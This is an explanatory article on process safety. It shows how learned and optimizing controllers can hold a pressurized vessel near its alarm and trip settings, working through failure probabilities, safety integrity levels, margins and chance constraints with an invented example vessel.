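# Learned controllers that run a plant close to its safety trip settings

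## Control systems, safety trips and learned controllers

Industrial plants that hold flammable, toxic or pressurized material usually have two separate automatic systems. The basic process control system (BPCS) runs the plant by reading pressures, temperatures, flows and levels many times a minute and moving valves to keep them near chosen values. The safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own instruments and valves, and acts only when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, called the trip setting. It then shuts down the equipment concerned. Engineers base the required reliability of the SIS partly on an estimate of how often the process will reach that limit. If the estimate is low, they can build a simpler and cheaper SIS.

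Over the last decade, researchers have begun to design learned controllers for the BPCS or the layer just above it. A learned controller's decision rule, or the plant model behind it, is fitted to data or simulation rather than written by hand. Such a controller may hold the plant much closer to its trip settings, and for much longer, than the people who sized the SIS expected.

### An example vessel

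In a simple example, gas enters a pressure vessel through a feed line and leaves through an outlet valve, which the BPCS moves to keep the pressure steady. The settings are invented for illustration (one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure).

| Pressure | Setting | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bar | Normal operation | The BPCS adjusts the outlet valve |
| 28 bar | High alarm | An alarm sounds and an operator steps in |
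| 30 bar | Trip setting | The SIS closes the feed |
| 33 bar | Relief valve | A mechanical valve opens and vents gas to the flare |

Real designs have the same layout. *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020), a set of lecture slides by a Honeywell safety engineer, gives the example of a vessel that normally runs at 3 bar, with an alarm at 3.5 bar, a trip at 3.75 bar, a relief valve at 4.0 bar and a shell rated for 5 bar.

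Suppose a downstream valve suddenly closes while gas keeps coming in. The BPCS opens the outlet valve fully, but this has no effect and the pressure rises. At 28 bar an alarm sounds, and the operator has until the pressure reaches 30 bar to act. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, points out that the operator usually relies on the control system's screens and valves to intervene, so the alarm and the control system are not fully independent. At 30 bar the SIS takes over. It needs some seconds to detect the pressure, process the signal and close a large valve, and the relief valve is set three bar above the trip to allow for this. If the SIS also fails, the relief valve is the last protection against a leak.

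By contrast, according to *Control systems*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), companies install process control, the job of the BPCS, "primarily" for economic reasons: steady operation, good product and low energy use. The BPCS also copes with most disturbances. According to Lundteigen, those it cannot cope with originate in another system, an external event, or a hardware or software failure in the control system itself.

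### The parts of a safety function

An SIS normally performs many protective actions. Each action against a single hazard is a safety instrumented function (SIF), and reliability requirements apply to each SIF. The SIF on the example vessel shuts off the feed when the pressure is too high. It consists of a sensor (a pressure transmitter), a logic solver (a small dedicated computer) and a final element (a shutdown valve in the feed line).

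The transmitter sends its reading to the logic solver, which cuts power to a solenoid valve if the reading exceeds 30 bar. The solenoid valve then releases the air or hydraulic pressure holding the shutdown valve open, and a spring closes the shutdown valve. Engineers design the chain this way so that a power cut or a broken wire also shuts off the feed. The drawback is an occasional spurious trip, a shutdown when the pressure was fine.

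The SIF should share no parts with the BPCS if it is to count as a separate safeguard. The example vessel therefore has two pressure transmitters, one for each system.

### Demands, and faults that wait for them

A demand occurs when the process reaches the trip setting and the SIF has to act. Lundteigen excludes spurious trips and test activations, since neither is a response to a hazardous situation. On the vessel, a demand occurs each time the true pressure reaches 30 bar, whether the cause is a jammed outlet valve, a blocked line downstream, or an ordinary disturbance while the controller was running the vessel at 29 bar.

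SIF components can fail safely or dangerously. Goteti's first example is a pressure transmitter. If it reads too high, it trips the plant early, which is a nuisance but safe. If it reads too low, the real pressure can pass the trip setting while the logic solver still receives a reading below it. A shutdown valve fails safely if it closes by itself and dangerously if it seizes open. Built-in diagnostics catch some dangerous failures quickly, and these hardly affect the calculated result if technicians repair them within hours. Those that the diagnostics miss are called dangerous undetected failures, and most of the calculation is about them.

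Suppose the shutdown valve on the example vessel seizes open in March and its next test is in December. The fault doesn't show during normal operation, because the valve is meant to be open then. If the pressure stays below 30 bar for those nine months, the technicians find the fault at the test and free the valve, and no harm is done. If the pressure reaches 30 bar even once, the feed stays open and only the relief valve is left to protect the vessel. The risk therefore depends on both how often the SIF fails and how often the plant places a demand on it.

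The scheduled check is called a proof test. Lundteigen describes one for a pressure transmitter. A technician closes a manual valve to isolate the transmitter from the process, and control room staff block the SIF's output so that the test does not stop production. The technician then pumps the pressure in the transmitter's tubing up to the trip setting, and the control room staff check that the logic solver registers the right value and sets its output. Plants seldom test the whole chain from sensor to valve at once, because that would interrupt production. HSE asks that tests reveal all the dangerous failures that normal operation leaves hidden. It also asks that tests take place under the conditions expected at a real trip, or that the plant's operator explain how it will find faults that appear only under those conditions.

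### The average probability of failure on demand

PFDavg, the average probability of failure on demand, combines the failure rate and the test interval into one number. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, derives it for a single-channel function, which has one sensor, one logic solver and one valve, with no spares.

Let $\lambda$ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per year and $\tau$ the time between proof tests in years. Just after a test the function works. If the failure rate is constant, the probability that the function has failed by time $t$ after the test is

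$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t$$

where the approximation holds as long as $\lambda t$ is small, say below 0.1. The probability thus climbs in a nearly straight line from zero until the next test, when technicians repair whatever they find and it drops back to zero. The average height of that sawtooth is

$$\text{PFDavg} = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda \tau}{2}$$

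For the example vessel, take 0.04 dangerous undetected failures a year for the whole chain (one every 25 years) and a test once a year:

$$\text{PFDavg} = \frac{0.04 \times 1}{2} = 0.02$$

The exact exponential gives 0.0197, so the approximation is accurate enough here. A simpler calculation gives the same result. A failure at a random moment in the year stays hidden for half a year on average, and 0.04 failures a year times half a year each makes 2% of the time. Averaged over many years, the SIF is out of action for about a week per year without anyone knowing at the time.

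The real probability of failure rises from zero just after a test to 0.04 just before the next, and Goteti justifies using the average on the grounds that nobody knows when the demand will come. This is sound if the timing of demands does not depend on the test schedule or the state of the SIF. A plant that operated most roughly in the weeks before each test would face a failure probability nearer 0.04. The formula also assumes that the test finds every dangerous fault, that repair leaves the equipment as good as new, and that the failure rate does not change with age.

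Most of the failure rate tends to sit in the valve. With yearly tests and dangerous undetected failure rates of 0.1 a year for an ordinary valve assembly, 0.01 for the transmitter and 0.001 for the logic solver, Goteti arrives at

$$0.05 + 0.005 + 0.0005 = 0.0555$$

and nine tenths of that comes from the valve. He then tries several ways to get the total below 0.01. Monthly tests bring it under 0.005. A valve with a tenth of the failure rate gives 0.0105, a near miss. Fitting two valves, either of which can stop the flow, gives 0.008 in his slides, where he squares the average for one valve. Lundteigen's formula for a pair, $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$, puts the total nearer 0.009, because both valves are most likely to be broken at the same time, late in the interval. None of these remedies has anything to do with the demand rate, which appears nowhere in the formula.

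### Safety integrity levels

Standards sort the required reliability into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SIL). The generic standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, and the process industry works from its own version, IEC 61511. For a function that the plant calls on no more than once a year, the bands are these:

| Level | PFDavg | Failures to act, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 demand in 10 |
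| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 demand in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 demand in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 demand in 10,000 |

The example SIF, at 0.02, falls in SIL 1, so it is expected to fail to act on one demand in 50. For functions called on more often, the standards instead use the frequency of dangerous failure per hour. The committee behind IEC 61508 never published its reasons for the bands. Lundteigen supposes that a device which fails more than once in ten demands hardly counts as a safety function, and that nobody could collect enough evidence to support a claim below 0.00001. Process plants mostly use SIL 1 and SIL 2, and rarely SIL 3, because they combine several safeguards.

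The level that a given SIF needs depends on the demand rate, which is multiplied by the probability that the other safeguards fail. In Goteti's example, the pressure control loop fails once in ten years, the relief valve fails to open once in a hundred demands, and the company tolerates one fatal explosion in 100,000 years. With only the loop and the relief valve, the explosion rate is 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or one in 1,000 years. To meet the company's limit, the SIF must fail no more than once in a hundred demands. If the loop failed once a year, the SIF could fail no more than once in a thousand.

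### Fixed loops, models and learned rules

Most of a plant's lowest-level controllers are PID (proportional, integral, derivative) loops. A PID loop calculates the difference between the measured pressure and the setpoint, then moves the outlet valve according to the sum of three terms, which are based on the present difference, its accumulated total and its rate of change. An engineer tunes a constant for each term. The setpoint, 24 bar on the example vessel, comes from a person or another system, and the loop never changes it.

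Model predictive control (MPC) is a more ambitious method with a long record in industry. It uses a model of the plant to work out a whole series of future moves. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, a 2025 paper on insulin dosing, gives the general form, and *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025) states it in nearly these terms:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} L(x_k,u_k) + M(x_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k), \;\; g(x_k,u_k)\le 0$$

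Here $x_k$ is the state of the plant at step $k$ (pressure, temperature and so on), $u_k$ is the control move, $L$ is the cost of each step and $M$ is the cost of the final state. The model $f$ predicts the next state from the present one, and $g \le 0$ expresses the limits, for instance that pressure must stay below 28 bar. The controller solves the problem, applies only the first move, measures the plant again and starts over. If the cost rewards throughput and more pressure means more throughput, the solution can settle at a pressure that nobody entered.

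In the conventional version, engineers build $f$ by hand from physics and plant tests. This is hard for many chemical processes because, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), the underlying physical and chemical phenomena are often too poorly understood for an accurate first-principles model. One kind of learned controller therefore keeps the optimizer but replaces the model with a neural network trained on plant records, often a recurrent network, which suits time series. In *T2S-MPC* (2026), the network learns only the error of a simpler nominal model and keeps adapting while the controller runs. The pressure limit is still an explicit constraint, $g \le 0$, but the optimizer applies it to predicted pressures, and a network trained on years of operation at 24 bar has had little data on how the vessel behaves at 29 bar.

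Reinforcement learning removes the optimizer from daily operation. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe the aim as a policy, which is a rule that takes the state of the plant and returns a control move or a probability for each possible move. Training runs the policy through very many episodes, usually in simulation, scores each step on measures such as distance from setpoint and energy used, and adjusts the policy to reduce the expected total. After training, the plant computer only has to evaluate the policy. Some methods continue training on the real process. Bloor and colleagues cite one for bioprocesses that trains first on an approximate model and then on the true plant, to correct for the model's errors.

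The two methods also treat limits differently. A conventional MPC problem forbids a predicted pressure above the limit. In Bloor and colleagues' formulation of the learning problem, the state must stay within bounds at each step with probability at least $1-\delta$. One widely used framework, the constrained Markov decision process, requires only that the policy respect the limits on average, which the survey describes as "typically insufficient" for most engineering systems. Even with $\delta = 0.001$ and one-minute steps, a controller may spend about 526 minutes a year beyond the limit and still satisfy its constraint. The formulation doesn't specify whether those minutes can come as one long excursion or hundreds of short ones, which makes a large difference if the limit is a trip setting. Standard reinforcement learning also lacks the stability guarantees that control engineers expect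 from older methods.

Controllers that combine learning with model predictive control (MPC) are common. *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a review, includes a scheme in which reinforcement learning replaces the numerical solver inside MPC. Other researchers train a network to copy an existing MPC controller so that the copy can run on a small chip.

### Where a learned controller acts

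At the lowest level, a learned controller moves valves directly, either in place of a PID loop or wrapped around one. In some of the work that Bloor and colleagues survey, the PID loop still controls the valve and learning is used to tune its constants. One level up, the learned controller chooses setpoints and conventional loops carry them out. On the example vessel, it might raise the pressure setpoint from 24 to 27 bar when electricity is cheap, and the old PID loop would hold the pressure at 27 as closely as it held it at 24. Bloor and colleagues describe a layered design of this sort, in which a learned policy sets an economic schedule and an MPC controller below it handles the constraints. In the most cautious arrangement, the system only proposes a setpoint, which an operator accepts or refuses.

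Whether a learned controller suggests setpoints or writes them itself matters less for safety than one might think, because operators who accept nearly every suggestion will run the plant at nearly the same pressure as the controller would. Advice does add a person who can notice that the vessel has spent the whole week at 27.9 bar.

Regulators have mostly had the advisory kind in mind. HSE's page, written when parts of IEC 61508 were still in draft, treats expert systems as support tools for operators and calls direct control by a learning system "novel" and in need of its own risk assessment. Nine government agencies from seven countries put their names to the much more recent *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means the computers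 that run physical plant. The risks named in the document include process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes. Getting the objective right is also difficult. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), based on a deployment in a research factory, lists the weighting of the reward among the problems encountered, along with delayed rewards and dependence on a simulator.

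### The demand rate as a design assumption

Suppose that the designers of the example SIF assumed one demand in ten years. With a PFDavg of 0.02, the SIF would fail on demand 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. The pressure would then pass 30 bar with the feed still open, and the relief valve would have to limit it. The company then installs a learned controller that holds the vessel at 27.9 bar, just under the alarm, because throughput is better there. Disturbances that used to peak at 27 bar start from a higher base, and some of them reach 30 bar. If demands now come once a year, the relief valve has to limit the pressure once in 50 years. The transmitter, logic solver, shutdown valve and test schedule have not changed, so PFDavg is still 0.02 and the SIF is still in SIL 1.

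Under HSE guidance, a control system should be built and maintained so that its failure does not place a demand rate on the protective system that the design did not anticipate. HSE also gives a rule of thumb that the interval between proof tests should be about a tenth of the time between demands. A yearly test meets this if demands come once a decade, but falls far short if they come once a year. The rule about demand rates concerns failure, however, and the controller on the example vessel has not failed, because it is doing what its owners trained it to do. The SIF was sized for a certain demand rate, and a new controller can change that rate without anyone touching the safety hardware.

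## What it means to run persistently near a trip setting

A plant runs persistently near a trip setting when, in normal operation, its controller holds a variable for weeks or months at a time within a margin that the designers reserved for another purpose. A fixed distance from the setting would be a poor definition because 2 bar can mean hours of warning on one vessel and seconds on another.

### Three measures of margin

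Margin is the distance between a variable's normal operating value and its trip setting. Engineers can state it in the variable's units, in standard deviations (the typical size of the variable's ordinary fluctuations), or as the time a credible failure would take to bring the variable to the trip setting.

Suppose the old controller on the example vessel held 24 bar with a standard deviation of 0.3 bar. The learned controller holds 27.9 bar with a standard deviation of 0.03 bar. If the outlet suddenly blocks, the pressure rises by 6 bar a minute.

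| Margin to the 30 bar trip | Old controller, 24 bar | Learned controller, 27.9 bar |
|---|---|---|
| In bar | 6 | 2.1 |
| In standard deviations | 20 | 70 |
| In time after a blocked outlet | 60 seconds | 21 seconds |

The vessel has lost about two thirds of its margin in bar and in seconds, while its margin in standard deviations has more than tripled. The learned controller has made the vessel safer against the ordinary fluctuations used to calculate the last figure, but an engineer who tracked only that figure would overlook rare faults. A month of quiet data doesn't include the valve that jams once in ten years, and smooth control beforehand doesn't slow the pressure rise once the outlet has blocked.

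The margin in seconds can also shrink while the margin in bar stays the same. With the outlet shut, the pressure rises at a rate proportional to the feed. If the controller also raises the feed by a quarter, the vessel is still 2.1 bar from the trip but will reach it in only 17 seconds.

The time also depends on which failure one assumes. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, simulated a British refinery's steam system in which water sprays cool the steam to 230°C and the trip is set at 280°C. The steam took 44 seconds to reach the trip setting when the high-pressure spray failed, but only 6 seconds when all the spray water failed. A margin in time therefore means little unless the engineer names the failure it assumes, and the safest choice is the fastest credible failure.

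### Between normal operation and the trip

The 6 bar below the example vessel's trip might break down as follows. The last row covers the 3 bar above it.

| Pressure | What the room is for | What the design assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 25 bar | Ordinary variation | Normal fluctuations stay within 1 bar |
| 25 to 27 bar | Upsets | Common disturbances die away without an alarm |
| 27 to 28 bar | Measurement error | The two transmitters differ by no more than 1 bar |
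| 28 to 30 bar | The operator's response | Alarms are unusual and leave time to act |
| 30 to 33 bar | The SIF's response | The feed closes before the relief valve opens |

These figures are invented, but designers of fuel tanks work out real ones in much the same way. Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group set out the method in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. Each distance is a response time multiplied by the rate at which the level rises. In one of the group's examples, a tank 20 meters high fills at up to 1,200 cubic meters an hour, which raises the level by 4 centimeters a minute. The group allows two minutes for the trip to stop the flow, so the trip sits 8 centimeters below the level at which the tank's floating roof would strike the structure above it. The alarm is five minutes of filling, or 20 centimeters,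 below the trip, and the normal fill level is the same distance below the alarm.

The operator's five minutes have to cover noticing the alarm, working out what is wrong, deciding what to do and doing it, which may mean walking to a valve on the far side of the site. The group advises companies to walk through the task with their operators, add time for hesitation and poor communication, and consider an operator who has never seen the alarm before. Even then, companies may not assume a failure rate below one in ten for an ordinary alarm response. The group insists that routine filling stop before the alarm sounds, because an alarm that sounds at the end of every normal fill can't also signal that a fill has gone too far.

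At 27.9 bar, the learned controller on the example vessel leaves no margin for upsets and almost no allowance for measurement error. It recovers a little margin by running smoothly, since its own fluctuations need only about 0.1 bar. A 2 bar disturbance now peaks near 30 bar instead of 27, so it sets off the alarm and may reach the trip. The operator still has the same 2 bar to work with after the alarm, but must now deal with disturbances that the control system used to absorb. If someone raises the alarm setting to prevent these alarms, the operator loses part of that 2 bar.

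By the same arithmetic, the learned controller could run at 24.9 bar without using up any margin. Its fluctuations would reach 25 bar, as the old controller's did, and a 2 bar disturbance would still peak at 27 bar. This is why nuclear engineers measure margin from the top of the normal range, not the middle. *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (Arnholt, 2011), written for a small reactor design, defines the operating margin as the trip setting minus the normal upper limit.

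ISA (2000), the professional society for automation engineers, recommends that nuclear plants set operational limits on critical variables so that even the most severe transient leaves the plant within its design limits. This holds as long as the plant starts inside the operational limits. A learned controller will stay within those limits only if someone has entered them as constraints. On an ordinary process plant, the top of the normal range may exist only as a habit of the operators.

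### Between the trip and the equipment limit

The 3 bar above the trip gives the SIF time to work. IEC 61511 defines process safety time as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event if the SIF does not act. Ed Marszal, a member of the committee that maintains the standard, explained on the Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast in January 2025 why this definition misleads designers.

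His example is a reactor that loses its cooling pump. Coolant keeps flowing for a while, the reactor slowly warms past its normal range to the trip setting, and the metal sleeve around the temperature sensor must also heat up. All of this time counts towards the process safety time, even though the SIF cannot act during it. Marszal said the next edition would base the requirement on the maximum equipment response time (MERT), which runs from the moment the sensor reaches the trip setting to the hazardous event.

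Gould writes the relation as a sum:

$$\text{process safety time} = \text{time to trip} + \text{available SIF response time}$$

For a blocked outlet on the example vessel, taking the relief valve's 33 bar as the end point, this gives

$$60 + 30 = 90 \text{ seconds at 24 bar}, \qquad 21 + 30 = 51 \text{ seconds at 27.9 bar}$$

The learned controller has cut the process safety time almost in half, but the SIF still has 30 seconds to act after the process reaches the trip point. Whether the SIF is fast enough depends on those 30 seconds, and designers who use the whole process safety time can badly overestimate the time available. A common rule of thumb is that a SIF should respond within half the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, measures that time from the trip point, which gives a limit of 15 seconds here. Applied to the 90 seconds of the formal definition,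 the same rule would allow 45 seconds, which is longer than the SIF has.

Most SIFs are fast enough under either reading. Kenexis starts from a general requirement of 10 seconds, with one second each for the sensor and the logic solver and eight for the valve. Large valves are slower, and Marszal mentions a 30-inch valve for which the whole function might need 32 seconds. Such a SIF would pass the 45-second check on the example vessel, but its valve would still be closing when the pressure reached 33 bar.

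Dearden treats the unused half as an allowance for aging, because deposits and worn seals slow valves and sensors. He calculates that the rule allows for response times to grow by 7% a year, compounded over ten years. He considers 7% a reasonable starting point where material crystallizes or settles in the instruments, but generous for clean equipment, for which he suggests 2%.

Some of the distance above the trip setting allows for instrument error rather than time. In Arnholt's worked example, protection has to act before the true pressure reaches 1,047 pounds per square inch (psi). He combines seven sources of error in the transmitter and the logic by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, because independent errors are seldom all in the same direction. This gives 31.4 psi, whereas simply adding the errors would give about 52 psi. He subtracts the 31.4 psi and a further 55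 psi, chosen by engineering judgment, from 1,047 psi to get a trip setting of 960.6 psi.

A controller in the BPCS can't change the trip setting or the relief valve's set pressure, so it can't reduce the 3 bar between them, but it can shorten the time the pressure takes to rise through it. If the controller raises the feed by a quarter, a blocked outlet takes the pressure from 30 to 33 bar in 24 seconds instead of 30, and Dearden's rule allows the SIF 12 seconds instead of 15. A SIF that takes 14 seconds would meet the rule at the original feed rate but fail it at the higher one.

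Stored heat gives a controller another way to reduce the time the SIF has to act. Gould's trip protects a carbon-steel pipe whose limit is 280°C, and the pipe wall heats up more slowly than the steam inside it. After the high-pressure spray fails, the wall takes 6 minutes 56 seconds to reach its limit. Gould delays the trip for five of those minutes to give the control system a chance to recover without a shutdown. This leaves 72 seconds for the SIF, which Gould estimates will need between 15 and 60 seconds.

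Gould's simulations start from a steady 230°C. If a learned controller held the steam at 270°C, the wall would start 10 degrees below its limit instead of 50, and the pipe might fail before the five-minute delay was over. Gould also gives no credit for favorable control action and assumes that the remaining spray valve stays where it is. The same rule should apply to a learned controller, however quickly it reacts in simulation, because its failure may be why the SIF has to act.

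### Excursions, quality limits and slow damage

Persistence matters because failures happen at unpredictable times. If the vessel spent one hour a year at 27.9 bar under the old controller, a blocked outlet would have about a 1 in 8,760 chance of happening during that hour. The learned controller keeps the vessel at that pressure all the time, so every blocked outlet would happen there.

Emerson's *Operational Limits* (2026) advises plants to track how often a variable enters the band between alarm and trip, and how long it stays there, as an early sign of demands on the trip. Emerson sells the software for this, but the advice is sensible for excursions. This tracking would miss the example vessel, which spends months at 27.9 bar without entering the band. A plant with a learned controller also needs to track the distance between its normal operating point and the alarm.

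Many of a controller's operating limits are unrelated to the SIS. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers notes in its glossary entry *Operating Limits* that these values usually protect product quality or efficiency, although they may include safe limits. A controller may hold a reactor at 119°C all year because the product spoils above 120°C. If the trip is at 160°C, a small overshoot spoils the batch but places no demand on the SIF. If the trip is at 123°C, the same controller is also running close to the trip, but the quality limit alone doesn't show this.

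Slow damage differs from both because it needs no crossing. A furnace tube that runs 20 degrees too hot ages too quickly the whole time, even if the trip setting is far away. The remedy is inspection and a lower temperature, and a more reliable SIF would not help. Equipment that runs near a trip setting, by contrast, may be undamaged after a year without upsets.

### Hard cases

Running near the trip is harmless if the designers' estimates of how often the process will reach the trip, and how fast it will rise from there, still hold at the new operating point. A steady reading alone does not show that they do. Suppose the example vessel runs at 29 bar with a standard deviation of 0.01 bar, and the alarm has been raised to 29.5 bar. Although the pressure is 100 standard deviations below the 30 bar trip, a blocked outlet would take it there in ten seconds. If the feed compressor could not deliver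 more than 29.5 bar, however, a blocked outlet could not raise the pressure to 30 bar. Unless something else could, such as a fire, the vessel could stay at 29 bar for years without placing a demand on the SIF.

A tank that fills slowly can look closer to its trip than it is. In the leadership group's example, the normal fill level is 40 centimeters below the trip. That gap is only 2% of the tank's height, but filling it takes ten minutes at the full rate. If a learned controller keeps the level just under the alarm and fills at a tenth of that rate, the operator has about 50 minutes before the trip, which is ample if someone notices. However, according to *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, storage problems that develop over a period of time are particularly hard to detect. If the controller can raise the filling rate, the 50 minutes can also shrink to five, so the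 tank is safe at that level only with a cap on the rate.

Compressors are harder to judge. If the flow through a centrifugal compressor falls too low, the compressor surges, which means the flow reverses in violent pulses that can wreck the machine within seconds. Many compressors are most efficient not far from that point, so their designers expect them to run there and provide a fast dedicated controller that opens a recycle valve as surge approaches. A compressor at its intended distance from surge is close to its limit by any measure, but it uses up none of its safety margin because the designers sized the protection for that operating point. If a learned controller trims that distance from 10% of flow to 4% to save energy, it removes margin that the recycle valve needs to open in time, and the original estimates no longer apply.

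In some plants, the trip setting was too cautious from the start. Yu, Pei and Ma (1989) used a simulation of the Maanshan reactor in Taiwan to show that its operators could relax two trip settings, which would widen the operating margin and eliminate unnecessary trips. On such a plant, the old controller also ran near the trip, so a learned controller that keeps the same operating point doesn't make the problem worse. The plant's owners may be able to move the trip, but they first need to recalculate the margin above it. Raising the example vessel's trip to 31 bar would give the controller one more bar of margin but cut the time the SIF has to act from 30 seconds to 20.

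## Why optimizing controllers move towards trip settings

The learned controller on the example vessel settled at 27.9 bar, just under the alarm, although nobody had entered that pressure as a setpoint. The argument that optimizing controllers will tend to do this has four premises:

1. The most profitable operating point often lies on a constraint.
2. Engineers derive the constraint they give the controller from the alarm or trip setting.
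3. A learned controller can hold a variable closer to that constraint than its predecessor did.
4. Nothing in the controller's objective charges for demands on the SIS.

If all four hold, the controller will move towards the trip setting and stay there. Each of them fails on some plants.

### Profit and constraints

If profit rises with pressure over the whole permitted range, the most profitable permitted pressure is the highest one. In a plant with many variables, an optimizer likewise continues any change that still raises profit until it reaches a limit, which engineers then call an active constraint.

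Profit can also peak before the plant reaches any limit. If compression costs on the example vessel rise faster than revenue, the most profitable pressure might be 26 bar, and the controller would stop there even if the alarm were at 35 bar.

*Sensitivity-based dynamic performance assessment for model predictive control with Gaussian noise* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2022) compares tracking MPC, which holds a given target, with economic MPC, which minimizes an objective directly and so finds its own operating point. On one simulated chemical reactor, changing the objective changed which limits the optimum lay on. When the objective was the sum of concentration and temperature, the optimum lay on the lower limits of both. When the objective rewarded conversion of the raw material and penalized heat use, the optimum lay on the limits for flow and heating instead. The temperature then settled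 at 537 K, away from its own limits, so a plant like this can run at full capacity without approaching a temperature trip.

In another case from Liu and colleagues, the temperature settled at 616 K, well above its lower limit of 600 K. They call optima away from the limits very common and desirable in practice. However, their cost function for this case included two extra terms that grow steeply near the limits, added to push the reactor away from them. Without those terms, the cost function would be lowest with both variables at their limits. An optimum away from the limits may therefore reflect a designer's caution more than the economics of the process, and a new controller with a simpler objective would not include that caution.

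### Where the limit comes from

The engineer who sets up the controller has to enter a maximum permitted pressure. The alarm setting, 28 bar, is a natural choice because it may be the lowest documented limit. The top of the normal range, 25 bar, may not be written down anywhere.

This premise rests more on reasoning than on data. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for keeping a learned controller within its limits. Pan's group and Liu's both take the limits as given, and neither shows how they are chosen in real plants.

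Two things can keep the controller from running the plant close to the alarm setting. Another limit, such as one that protects product quality, may stop it first, or a careful engineer may enter a limit of 25 bar instead of 28. But if moving from 24 to 27.9 bar earns the company an extra €450,000 a year, or about €115,000 per bar, the lower limit gives up roughly €345,000 a year, and the company probably bought the controller to earn that money.

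A controller can also learn the trip setting when nobody enters a limit. If the training simulation stops every run that reaches 30 bar, a policy trained by reinforcement learning will learn where the trip is, because it receives no reward after the run stops.

### Back-off and chance constraints

A controller can't aim exactly at 28 bar, since ordinary fluctuations would then put the pressure above the limit about half the time. It needs a back-off, a distance kept between its target and the constraint. Engineers often size the back-off with a chance constraint, the same kind of per-step limit that Bloor and colleagues use, here for a pressure $p_t$ and a limit $L$:

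$$P(p_t \le L) \ge 1 - \delta$$

If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest target that satisfies this is

$$\text{target} = L - z\sigma$$

where $z$ depends only on $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.001$, $z$ is 3.09. The example vessel's two controllers had standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.03 bar, which gives these targets:

| Limit entered | Old controller, σ = 0.3 bar | Learned controller, σ = 0.03 bar |
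|---|---|---|
| 28 bar (alarm) | 27.07 bar | 27.91 bar |
| 30 bar (trip) | 29.07 bar | 29.91 bar |

A one-in-a-thousand chance constraint at the alarm produces the learned controller's operating pressure of 27.9 bar. The table also shows that the old controller could have run at 27.07 bar with the same limit and objective, but it ran at 24 bar because someone had entered that value. Of the 3.9 bar of margin that the vessel lost, about 3.1 came from letting an optimizer choose the pressure and only 0.8 from the learned controller's smaller fluctuations.

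An optimizing controller may not be steadier. When the optimum was away from the limits in Liu and colleagues' study, economic MPC let the temperature vary more than tracking MPC did, with a standard deviation of 1.56 K against 1.24 K. When the optimum was on the limits, economic MPC let it vary less, at 0.82 K against 1.43 K by their calculation. Neither controller was learned, so this is indirect evidence. Once a chance constraint binds, there is at least an incentive for steadiness, because each 0.1 bar taken off the standard deviation lets the target rise by 0.31 bar.

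Liu and colleagues also tested how well a back-off works. They calculated in advance how much the reactor would vary because of measurement and process noise, then raised each lower limit by three standard deviations, which moved the temperature limit from 500 K to about 502.5 K. In simulation under economic MPC, 0.1036% of the concentration data and 0.1978% of the temperature data still crossed the original limits, compared with the 0.125% they expected. The cost function rose by 0.50%, but it was just concentration plus temperature, so this increase gives little indication of how much money a real plant would lose by using a back-off.

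Over a year, 0.1978% comes to about 17 hours. This may be acceptable for a quality limit, where some of the product is slightly off specification. If the limit were a trip setting, the first crossing would shut the plant down. Whether a back-off of three standard deviations is cautious therefore depends on what happens at the limit.

### A violation budget gets spent

Many methods of constrained reinforcement learning express a limit as a budget, such as the 526 minutes a year above 28 bar that $\delta = 0.001$ allows. If more pressure means more profit, a policy that used only 300 of those minutes could earn more with a slightly higher target and still stay within the budget. The best policy therefore uses all 526 minutes, unless profit peaks or another limit stops the controller first. A well-trained controller will use up the budget every year, even though an engineer may think of it as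 a worst case.

The form of the budget matters as much as its size. Pan and colleagues use a joint chance constraint, which applies to a whole run and not to each step separately:

$$P(p_t \le L \text{ for every } t \text{ in the run}) \ge 1 - \omega$$

If a run lasts a day and $\omega$ is 0.001, at most one day in a thousand may contain a crossing, or about one day every 2.7 years. If $L$ is the trip setting, this limits the demand rate. A limit of 0.001 on each step would instead allow an average of 1.4 minutes beyond the setting every day. Pan and colleagues attribute the slow spread of reinforcement learning in industry to the difficulty of satisfying constraints.

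One method learns the controller's back-offs, the margins it keeps from each limit, by simulating many runs. It estimates how often the policy breaks a limit and adjusts one back-off per constraint with a root-finding algorithm. This tuning targets the permitted probability of breaking a limit, so it reduces back-offs that are too large as well as increasing those that are too small. A plant that starts with a generous margin will probably lose some of it.

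Any such calculation covers only the disturbances in the data or the simulator. If the outlet blocks once in ten years and holds the pressure above 28 bar for ten minutes, it uses an average of one of the 526 minutes allowed each year. The controller's best target would barely change if blockages became twice as common, even though a blocked outlet is what raises the pressure to the trip setting.

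### How training treats a trip

A trip costs money because production stops and the plant has to restart. The main objection to the claim that nothing penalizes demands is therefore that a controller trained to maximize profit might learn to avoid trips. Whether it does depends on what happens in the simulation when the pressure reaches 30 bar.

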